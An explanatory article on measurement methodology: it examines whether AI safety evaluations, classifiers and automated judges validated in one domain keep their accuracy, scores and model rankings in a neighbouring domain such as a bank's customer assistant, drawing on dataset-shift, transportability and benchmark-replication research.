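# How well safety evaluations validated in one domain transfer to neighbouring domains

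## What would it mean for a safety evaluation to transfer?

A safety evaluation is a procedure for judging an AI system's safety by its behaviour on chosen cases. Its designers usually check it in a single setting, the source domain, for example by reading a sample of a public chatbot's responses and confirming that the procedure marks the harmful ones. Other people then want to use it in a target domain, such as a medical helpline or a bank, where nobody has checked it. The evaluation transfers if its accuracy, its scores or its ranking of systems stays close to what it was in the source domain, and it can transfer in one of these respects but not another.

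Doctors have long asked what it means for a formula that predicts patients' risk to transfer, and employers have asked the same about hiring tests. For AI, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats every safety evaluation as an inference from test results to behaviour under conditions outside the test. The inference needs enough cases to tell a real difference from noise, test inputs that resemble those in deployment, and a pass that reflects a general property of the system rather than practice on the test items. A new domain most directly threatens the resemblance between test and deployment inputs. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in the real world, even where nobody has deliberately changed the domain.

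### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a company has built an evaluation for a public chatbot, and a bank wants to reuse it for an assistant that answers customers' questions about savings, loans and investments. The evaluation has six parts, and each can fit the bank's assistant badly for a different reason.

| Part | In the chatbot evaluation | Where it may fit the bank badly |
|---|---|---|
| Failure taxonomy | The list of harms to look for: hate speech, self-harm, weapons, sexual content | No entry for telling a pensioner to borrow against the house and buy shares |
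| Test cases | 1,000 prompts, mostly from people trying to provoke a harmful answer | Customers ask ordinary questions, and the harm lies in a wrong or unsuitable answer |
| Rubric | Written criteria and a scale, from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (detailed harmful help) | A refusal can itself hurt a customer who needs to stop a fraudulent payment |
| Raters or automated judge | A rater pool of crowdworkers, whose judgments serve as the reference, or a language model that applies the rubric in their place | Either may miss bad advice in a polite, confident tone |
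| Threshold | A response counts as unsafe from 4 upwards | A 3 may already be a serious fault in advice on a mortgage |
| Aggregation rule | The share of unsafe responses, with equal weight for every harm | A ruinous recommendation counts as much as a rude remark |

Some evaluations use a safety classifier, also called a guardrail model, for scoring. Developers train it to label text as safe or unsafe under a fixed taxonomy.

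Designers often choose the simplest threshold and aggregation rule available. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with a scoring method) and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Severity matters quite a lot for a bank, since its failures probably range from a clumsy sentence to a lost pension.

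When an evaluation fails to transfer, it helps to know whether its concepts or its measurements are at fault. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) separates what a concept means from how to measure it. In its running example, text that demeans social groups, a definition that leaves out common slurs is a conceptual fault, and a bug that drops one of the counts from the total is an operational one. The failure taxonomy is conceptual, and most of the scoring machinery is operational. So a better automated judge cannot help a bank whose taxonomy has no entry for unsuitable advice, because the judge will only apply the same incomplete list more faithfully.

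The test cases raise a separate problem. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, describe an evaluation as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. People tend to leave the population unstated. The chatbot company measured the share of harmful answers to hostile prompts, while the bank wants the share of harmful answers to its customers. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a sample from red teaming, where testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, is likely to vastly overstate how common that behaviour is in typical use.

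### How neighbouring domains differ

Two domains are neighbours when they share enough that people are tempted to reuse an evaluation from one in the other. The chatbot and the bank's assistant may have the same underlying model, the same language and many of the same users. Describing both settings on the same form can show how they differ. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, offer such a form, with fields for the population of users, the concept being measured and what every test case must contain. They filled it in with social workers in American schools, who describe a classroom scene to a chatbot (a child who keeps biting others, for example) and ask for questions to discuss with the teacher. A general set of chatbot prompts is unlikely to include that task, and even less likely to come with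 criteria for a good answer to it.

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that safety depends on who is using a system and for what purpose, while most evaluations test isolated prompts and responses without that context. A fund that can lose a third of its value in a year may suit somebody with savings and thirty years to wait, but not somebody who needs the money for rent in spring. The same answer recommending the fund would need a different safety label for each of them, which is a harder problem for an evaluation than a change in the mix of questions. Users' experience with AI matters too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cautions that findings from people who know AI tools well may not hold for those who don't.

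Tasks and rules also change. The chatbot writes poems and recipes, while the assistant advises on whether to merge three debts into one. A bank may have to follow rules about who can recommend a product and which warnings must accompany it, so an answer that is harmless on a public website could break those rules. Vocabulary can differ too, even when both domains use English. Traders use terms like "naked put" and "dead cat bounce", which a safety classifier trained only on public chat could misclassify.

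The form of deployment is easiest to overlook because the model may be exactly the same. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues, 68% test isolated, single-turn exchanges. In a real conversation, later inputs depend on the user's choices, the model's earlier answers, the interface and the surrounding workflow (*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, 2026). If the assistant can act, a record of success or failure doesn't show how serious a failure was. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) contrasts a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the project. At the bank, the equivalent contrast would be between a transfer that doesn't go through and one that goes to the wrong account.

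### Three different claims

When somebody says that an evaluation "works" in finance as well, they may mean any of the following:

- **Accuracy:** the instrument still separates safe from unsafe responses as well as it did.
- **Score:** a system that produced 9% unsafe responses in the source domain produces about 9% in the target domain.
- **Ranking:** the systems that came out safest in the source domain still come out safest.

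An evaluation can give the same score in two domains and be much less accurate in one of them. Suppose 10% of the chatbot's responses are unsafe, and the automated judge catches 90% of those and never flags a safe one. The score is 9%. If 18% of the financial assistant's responses are unsafe and the judge catches only half of them, still without flagging any safe ones, the score is again 9%. A manager who compares the two scores will conclude that nothing has changed, although the assistant gives unsafe responses nearly twice as often and the judge catches a much smaller share of them.

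An evaluation can transfer even if its score changes, just as a working thermometer can show 15 degrees in the cellar and 21 in the kitchen. If the evaluation remains accurate, the change in score reflects a real difference between the domains, which is useful to know. The bank therefore cannot use the old score as a substitute for running the test.

Requiring only that the ranking of systems transfers is a weaker demand in one respect, since every system's score can fall by twenty points without changing the order. A buyer choosing between models may need only the order. But the order can change between domains because systems have different strengths, and the one that handles hostile prompts best may know little about pensions. Models can also be hard to rank within a single domain. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, note that organisations use different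 protocols, judges and numbers of permitted attempts, which makes models difficult to compare. Scores taken from several developers' own reports therefore often can't be used to rank their models.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement, so running an identical procedure in both domains does not guarantee comparable results. The bank may have to alter the rubric to keep measuring the same thing.

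### Reliability, validity and validation

*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) describes reliability as the consistency of scores when someone repeats a measurement procedure. If the bank runs the evaluation twice on an unchanged assistant and gets 4% and then 11%, it has little to compare with the source domain. But consistency alone doesn't show that the evaluation measures safety, since a judge that flags every answer containing the word "debt" will also be perfectly consistent.

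Validity concerns what the scores mean. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint handbook from three American associations for education research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME), attributes validity to an interpretation of scores for a particular use, not to the test itself. Wallach and colleagues apply the same idea to AI, saying that anyone who uses an instrument in a new context has to examine its validity again. They admit that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough, and ask for more evidence where the stakes are higher.

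Construct validity is the extent to which an evaluation measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Evidence for it includes convergent validity, meaning that the results resemble those of validated instruments for the same or a similar concept, and discriminant validity, meaning that the results differ from those of instruments for dissimilar concepts. For example, a test of unsafe financial advice should largely agree with a panel of experienced advisers and agree much less with a test of rudeness. If its results closely match those of the rudeness test, it is probably measuring rudeness instead of unsafe advice.

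Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tried this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They used Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, around 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. Correlations between benchmarks for the same safety concept were often weak. Accuracy on the BBQ question set, a popular measure of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did.

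This bears on the ranking claim because benchmarks that share a label such as "bias" can evidently rank models differently. It is not a clean test of transfer, though, because the benchmarks differ in format, scoring and definition as well as in subject. Desai and colleagues note that two tests may disagree because they capture different but legitimate versions of one concept. They also had no validated benchmark to use as the standard, so they compared whole groups of benchmarks with each other.

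Medicine has the most settled vocabulary for validation. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) define internal validation as estimating a model's performance in the population that supplied its development data, for example by repeatedly holding back part of those data. External validation uses a different sample, such as patients from another place or period. If that sample comes from a different population or setting, it tests "transportability", the medical term closest to transfer. For the bank, testing on a fresh batch of the company's chatbot prompts would be internal validation, and testing on real customer conversations labelled by financial experts would be external. Collins and colleagues dislike the phrase "a validated model" because performance varies between places and periods, and no study can prove a model valid everywhere.

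Writers on AI agents use the similar terms "internal validity" and "external validity" differently. Internal validity is whether a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure, and external validity is whether that ability carries over to deployment. Which of the two a problem affects depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. For example, a test may limit how much text an agent can produce. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* counts this limit as a problem of external validity if the benchmark explicitly measures one particular configuration that includes the limit. If the benchmark is meant to measure what the model can do in general, the limit is a problem of internal validity because it distorts the score.

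### Measures of agreement and accuracy

Accuracy needs reference labels, and the labels usually come from people who disagree. Inter-rater reliability is the extent of their agreement. Raw agreement flatters them when one label is rare, so Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each call half of the responses unsafe and agree on 95% of them, kappa is 0.90. If each calls only 5% unsafe and they still agree on 95%, kappa is about 0.47, because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. Krippendorff's alpha similarly compares observed with expected disagreement, but also handles more than two raters, missing ratings and graded scales. The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores, and measures the share of variation that comes from real differences between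 responses rather than from raters or error. The ICC has ten forms with different assumptions, so *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) asks researchers to state which one they used.

Suppose we run a safety classifier on 10,000 labelled responses, of which 2,000 are unsafe. It catches 1,800 of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags 400 of the 8,000 safe ones. Its recall, the share of unsafe responses it catches, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of safe responses it flags, is 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that are unsafe, is 1,800 out of 2,200, or about 82%.

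If the same classifier screens 10,000 responses of which only 100 are unsafe, with the same recall and false positive rate, it catches 90 unsafe responses and wrongly flags 495 safe ones. Precision drops to 90 out of 585, about 15%. It drops only because unsafe responses fell from 20% of the total to 1%, which is the sort of change to expect between a red-team test set and ordinary customers.

The base rate distorts the score as well. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for the true share of unsafe responses. Then

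share flagged = *f* + (*r* − *f*) × *p*

which gives 22% when the truth is 20%, and 5.85% when the truth is 1%. The second figure is almost six times too high. A bank that knows *r* and *f* can solve for *p* and recover the 1%, but it needs the values for its own domain, so the repair works only where the accuracy claim holds or the bank has measured accuracy afresh.

This distortion doesn't change how systems rank if *r* and *f* are the same for all of them. If two assistants gave unsafe responses 2% and 4% of the time, the classifier would flag 6.7% and 8.4% of their responses, which ranks them correctly. But suppose the safer assistant adds long risk warnings, and these raise the classifier's false positive rate on its answers to 8%. The classifier would then flag about 9.6% of its responses, and the bank would choose the less safe assistant.

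Many classifiers give each response a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold determines which responses are flagged. Discrimination is how well the scores separate unsafe responses from safe ones. It is usually measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 30% of the responses it scores at 0.3 are unsafe. If all of that classifier's scores were halved, the probabilities would be wrong and a threshold of 0.5 would catch almost nothing. A bank that checked only AUC would miss this, because AUC would not change.

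Base rates also differ between types of harm, so the aggregation rule matters here too. Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate in each category by how often real users raise that category. In their example, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of those about hate, about twice the rate. After weighting by a collection of real chatbot conversations, they estimate about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate. These estimates are rough because the method assumes that real queries are as hard to refuse as the test prompts, which is doubtful. Still, a bank's customers raise a different mix of subjects, so the same failure rates by category would add up to a different total there.

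## Which differences between domains break an evaluation?

A bank's customers differ from a chatbot's users in more ways than anyone could list, and most of those differences probably leave an evaluation unharmed. Statisticians classify the rest by what changes in the joint distribution of cases and labels. Write *x* for a case, such as a question together with the assistant's answer, and *y* for the label it deserves, safe or unsafe. Then

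P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is how often a case *x* occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability that it deserves the label *y*. A dataset shift is any difference in P(x, y) between the source and target domains.

Covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y|x). The bank's assistant gets more questions about loans than the chatbot did and fewer about explosives, but a recipe for a bomb is still unsafe. Label shift changes P(y), the share of unsafe responses, but not P(x|y), so safe and unsafe responses each look the same as before. Label shift is why the classifier lost most of its precision when unsafe responses became rare. Concept shift changes P(y|x), so the same case deserves a different label, as when a bank's rules forbid an answer that is harmless on a public website.

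Whether a difference counts as concept shift depends partly on how much each test case records. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes changes in P(y|x) in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders. Missing information causes the same problem for safety labels. If a test case contains only a question and an answer, the same recommendation can be safe for young savers and unsafe for pensioners. Adding the user's age, savings and plans keeps each case's label the same across both groups, so only the mix of cases changes, which is much easier to correct.

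Concept shift can also be invisible in summary statistics. *Explanation Shift* (2022) gives an example in which two inputs swap their influence on the outcome. Suppose the chatbot company's raters give rudeness three times as much weight as financial risk when they rate how serious a fault is, and the bank's raters do the reverse. If rudeness and risk are independent and have the same distribution, the responses and the seriousness ratings will each be distributed the same way in both domains. A bank that compared only those distributions would find no shift and would use an evaluation based mostly on rudeness.

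### Reweighting and its limits

Suppose an automated judge gives the right label to 95% of cases where the possible harm is explicit, such as slurs or bomb recipes, and to 60% of cases where it is subtle, such as a friendly recommendation of an unsuitable loan. The chatbot company's test set is 80% explicit and 20% subtle, so the judge's accuracy there is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

At the bank the proportions are the other way round:

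0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%

The judge has not changed. The numbers are invented, but real judges' accuracy can also vary with the category of harm. Doctors call the same effect a change in case mix.

A bank that knows the 95% and the 60% can work out the 67% without labelling a single conversation as safe or unsafe. It only has to count how many of its own cases are of each kind. This is reweighting, and in general each source case gets the weight

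w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

Here every subtle case counts four times and every explicit case counts a quarter. This makes the estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on a few subtle cases. By the usual formula, (Σw)² / Σw², 1,000 source cases then give an estimate only about as precise as 308 equally weighted ones would. A bank that knows only the 88% figure can't do this reweighting, which is a good reason for developers to publish accuracy by category.

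Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, two computer scientists, worked out when a similar correction is legitimate for causal effects, for example when doctors in one city want to rely on a drug trial from another. The simplest transport formula in their theory, which they set out in *External Validity* (2015), is

P*(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(y | do(t), z) P*(z)

The asterisk marks the target population, do(t) means intervening to give treatment *t*, and *z* stands for the characteristics, such as age, in which the populations differ. The formula takes the effect at each age from the trial and the age distribution from the new city. The same calculation gave the 67%, with the judge's accuracy in place of the drug's effect and the type of harm in place of age.

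Pearl and Bareinboim decide what belongs in *z* by drawing a selection diagram, a graph of causes and effects with extra nodes that mark where the populations may differ. Adjusting for the wrong characteristic can introduce an error. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives an example in which two populations have the same age distribution, but another trait depends on age differently in each. Suppose the bank's judge does worse on young users' conversations because of what they ask about, and young users also use more slang. If the bank's customers are just as young as the chatbot's users but write more formally, the judge will be as accurate as before. Reweighting by slang would still raise the accuracy estimate, because formal writers would be counted as if they were older.

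Differences between domains can't always be corrected for. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that finds a transport formula whenever one exists, and examples where none does. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) gives two conditions for a valid correction. Among people with the same values of *z*, the outcome must not depend on which population they come from. The source population must also include people like those in the target (positivity).

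Positivity fails if the bank's assistant can move money and the chatbot's test set has no such cases. Suppose 20% of the bank's cases are explicit, 60% are subtle and 20% are money transfers. The judge gets 95% of the explicit cases and 60% of the subtle ones right, which is 0.2 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 55% of all cases. It could get every transfer wrong or every one right, so its overall accuracy is between 55% and 75%, and reweighting the old data can't narrow that range.

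The other condition fails when labels change their meaning. If a tenth of the answers once labelled safe break the bank's rules, the judge may still pass them, and each pass will count as correct under the old labels. This can also happen within a category that keeps its name. "Subtle harm" may have meant veiled insults at the chatbot company and means bad loans at the bank, in which case the 60% is not much use. The bank then needs new labels, though perhaps only for the categories in doubt.

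### Test sets that were meant to match

Most of the large experiments on dataset shift used image classifiers. A safety classifier that labels responses has a similar task, so a fall in image classifiers' accuracy on new photographs is relevant here. Researchers also tended to test many models on the same two sets of images, which showed whether the models ranked in the same order on both.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested image classifiers on new photographs and tried to keep everything else the same. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had been competing for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from the original source, Flickr, from a similar period, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to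 14 percentage points, and the best model went from 83% to 72%. On 2,000 new images collected for CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

The ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet, the original leader came third and the model in fourth place came first, both with about 72%, and most of the lower-ranked models that the paper highlights moved by one place or none. This is also evidence against the explanation that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, which should have made the newest models lose the most. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. A loss from overfitting that was the same for every model would still be compatible with these results.

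Accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers used the workers' votes. For each photograph, they calculated the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object, and they built three versions of the test set. In the main version, agreement averaged 73%, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original ImageNet. In the second, agreement averaged 85% and accuracy was 3.2 points lower. In the third, agreement averaged 93% and accuracy was 2.1 points higher. All three contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool. Similarly, if a chatbot company keeps only the test cases on which its raters agree, its test will be easier than the bank's unfiltered conversations and will overstate how well its judge performs.

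Even the main version was a poor match. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching had introduced a bias. An image's share of votes is a noisy estimate of how recognisable it is when only ten or so people vote. Many of the new photographs that equalled the old ones on votes had received a high share by chance, and were harder to recognise than that share suggested. After collecting new votes and correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop. So it would be wrong to cite the full drop as evidence that classifiers fail on nearly identical data.

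Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how every score can fall without changing the order. Each photograph has a difficulty, with mean μ and variance σ² across the test set, and each classifier has a skill *s*. Its accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A harder test set has a higher μ, which lowers every classifier's accuracy but can't put a less skilled one ahead. If we apply the inverse of Φ to the accuracies (the probit transform), the old and new results also fall on a straight line. Recht and colleagues don't claim that this is the true explanation, and its assumption that a single skill decides the results on both test sets is doubtful for safety evaluations.

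### Accuracy and agreement on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same straight line elsewhere. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy in the source domain with its accuracy in a target domain. The fit was often very close. R², the share of variation that the line explains, was 0.996 for the new ImageNet photographs and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line and rarely off it. The line usually ran well below the diagonal, where the two accuracies would be equal, so a model's source accuracy greatly overstated its target accuracy but was a very good predictor of how it ranked against other models.

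The line also offers a way to estimate accuracy without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree with each other follows a line with almost the same slope and intercept. Agreement needs no correct answers, only the models' outputs. The steps are as follows:

1. Run a collection of models on unlabelled cases from both domains.
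2. Record how often each pair agrees in each domain, and apply the probit transform.
3. Fit a line through the pairs to get its slope *a* and intercept *b*.
4. Predict each model's target accuracy as Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b).

With a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.4, for example, a model with 90% accuracy in the source domain should have about 77% in the target. A bank could try this with a few dozen safety classifiers and many unlabelled conversations. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers tailor to many tasks.

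Agreement can mislead because models sometimes make the same mistake. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement tracked accuracy almost perfectly when the data contained no spurious correlations, meaning associations that help in the source domain but have nothing to do with the right answer. When the data did contain them, the linear relationship became crescent-shaped and agreement was higher than accuracy. A bank relying on agreement would then overestimate its classifiers' accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* doesn't claim that the pattern is universal, and recommends first checking that the agreement rates form a line. This check is useful, but it can't replace a sample of labelled conversations.

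### Where rankings broke

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images, models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance on a two-way decision) to 95% at a new one. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue, which doesn't sound more drastic than many changes that preserved the linear fit. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the fit, to an R² of 0.44, but noise with the same statistical structure as the images restored it to 0.93. It is therefore hard to tell from a description of two domains whether a ranking will hold.

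*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains how such a spread can arise even among models with identical training. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the source domain. Which model we get then depends on an arbitrary choice like the random seed. The paper connects this to a lack of positivity, since the source domain has too few of the cases that would distinguish the models.

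Ten models trained to detect diabetic eye disease differed only in the random seed used in the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set, and two models with nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. The evidence from models for skin conditions was weaker. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain most of the difference.

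D'Amour and colleagues' language experiment is closer to safety evaluation. They trained BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models all did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. But the correlation between the models' gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and was only weakly related to accuracy on the main task. If a vendor retrains a safety classifier and it scores the same as before, a bank still has reason to test the new version on the bank's own cases.

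In other experiments, a model scores better on the source data by using a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a neural network on X-rays from two systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from the third, in Indiana.

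Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from the NIH, so predicting it from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time, which means a pneumonia detector could have used that information too. When Zech and colleagues took the detector trained on X-rays from both hospitals and tested it within each one separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

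They then tested this explanation by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network performed consistently in Indiana. When the rates differed about tenfold, it performed better on the pooled data from the two hospitals, but not in Indiana. This is unusually good evidence of a cause because the researchers changed the suspected factor themselves. However, the Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. Two of the study's five comparisons between internal and external performance also found no significant drop.

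A safety test set can easily have the same flaw. If its unsafe examples come from red-teamers and its safe ones from ordinary users, a classifier can get a high AUC by recognising how red-teamers write. Language models learn such shortcuts. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fine-tuned a language model to distinguish code from prose, using only Spanish code and English prose. When it was then given Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted them by language.

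### How large the drops are, and what causes them

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, countries and users. It treats a population as a mixture of domains, P = Σ q_d P_d, where q_d is the share of domain *d* and P_d is the distribution of data within it. Sometimes only the shares change, as in the example with the 88% and the 67%. In other datasets, the test domains had a share of zero in training, so positivity fails.

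Accuracy at detecting tumours fell from 93.2% to 70.3% at a new hospital. A classifier of toxic online comments was right 92.2% of the time on average, but only 56.0% on the demographic group where it did worst. Special training methods mostly failed to help, although one that concentrates on the worst group raised accuracy there to 70%. A toxicity classifier's average accuracy could therefore be a very poor guide for a bank whose customers disproportionately belong to a group the classifier handles badly.

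Koh and colleagues selected datasets in which performance fell substantially, so these drops are not typical. They also list real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including recognising objects from cars in different places and judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews from different users and periods.

Lower accuracy in a new domain may also mean only that the new cases are harder. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Densely planted wheat is difficult for any model, even one trained on plenty of it. To separate this difficulty from the effect of the shift, they kept the test images the same and changed the training data. A model trained on European fields scored 49.6% on North American ones, while a model whose training included North American fields scored 63.3%. The 13.7-point difference is a fairer estimate of the accuracy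 lost to the shift. A bank can make a similar comparison by testing the original judge and one adapted to banking on the same conversations. If both do badly, the bank probably has difficult cases, and buying a different judge may not help much.

### Averages that hide a reversal

Recent work casts doubt on how reassuring accuracy on the line is. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the target domain for subsets on which models that were more accurate in the source domain did worse. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays. For toxic comments, they found a negative correlation on about half of the target data, but in one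 set of drawings and photographs the largest such subset was only 6% of the data.

A search for reversals will tend to find some, so the results need checking. Salaudeen and colleagues chose each subset using one group of models and measured the correlation on another, and the X-ray result held even when the two groups had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the cases that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone can't explain the reversal. Certain conditions of the lining of the lungs were also more common in the X-ray subset (68% of patients) than in the full set (61%). The difference is modest, and nobody could have found the subset in advance without labels from the target domain. Still, it seems that a ranking can hold on average and be wrong for most of the patients.

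Vision-language models, which connect images with text, did not show the same reversal. The researchers had not trained these models on the source data. The models' correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. This may be good news for automated judges, which are also often general models that nobody trained on the source domain. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against interpreting the result as robustness, because both domains may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

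*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues more broadly that the line appears because most popular datasets lack the shifts that would lower the accuracy of models that rely on spurious correlations. It suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break these correlations. If the paper is right, the line partly reflects which datasets researchers chose.

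Wrong labels can also undermine an evaluation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation between source and target accuracy negative. Their 2024 preprint of the same title demonstrates this with handwritten digits whose colour usually matches the label. When the training data contained wrong labels, models that did better in the source domain did worse in the target. The usual positive correlation returned when the labels were clean, or when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong ones. Safety labels are often noisy, so developers of safety classifiers have some reason to worry.

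### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Small changes to the input can lower a language model's score. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), typos lowered accuracy on a task about prices from 96% to 80%, and rephrasing the sentences in another lowered it from 98% to 71%. In a third task, longer inputs lowered accuracy only from 97% to 96%.

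Tools that read a model's internal activations can also lose accuracy on datasets they were not fitted on. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) tested detectors of whether a model's code is correct. On the HumanEval programming tasks, mean accuracy was 50% for detectors fitted on HumanEval data and 42% to 43% for those fitted on other data. The drop was much larger on BigCodeBench, from 52% to either 35% or 22%, depending on which other data the detectors were fitted on.

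Model rankings have often transferred better than scores. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared exams written in a country's own language with translated versions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. For Swedish, Estonian and Lithuanian, the rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87 to 0.89, so about 94% of pairs of models were in the same order. The top five models were identical. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) tested seven language models on writing logging statements in six programming languages. The same two models came top in every language, although scores and the order of the other models varied.

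*SHELF* (2026) provides a stricter test because it set the criterion for success before running most of the comparisons. It ranked 24 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, on synthetic library records and on two collections of real ones. Rankings counted as agreeing if their rank correlation was at least 0.6, with an interval above zero. The criterion required agreement on at least three of four versions of the task, and the rankings agreed on all four.

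*Gold vs. Translation* cautions that strong models tend to do well on everything, so a high correlation between tests may reflect general strength and say little about whether one test can stand in for another. This matters a great deal to a buyer choosing among similarly strong models, because a test that distinguishes a large recent model from a small old one may not distinguish between two recent ones.

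Model rankings can change from one test to another even when the models differ widely in general ability. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared rankings on commonsense tests with rankings on practical tasks, using models from around one billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Models moved by six or seven places on average and the top three seldom matched, although such a wide range of sizes should keep the order fairly stable. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that correlations in estimated ability varied widely between pairs of tests, from 0.99 for the easy and hard versions of a science test to 0.80 for two years of a mathematics competition. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fitted poorly with most other tests. The paper recommends checking the correlation before transferring results between tests that are not obviously similar in design.

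The measure used for ranking can also fail on its own. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) examined perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the correct text. Across saved versions of one model, lower perplexity correlated with better performance in the source domain (r = −0.94). In the target domain, the most accurate version had some of the worst perplexity because it was very confident when it was wrong, so anyone choosing by perplexity would have rejected it.

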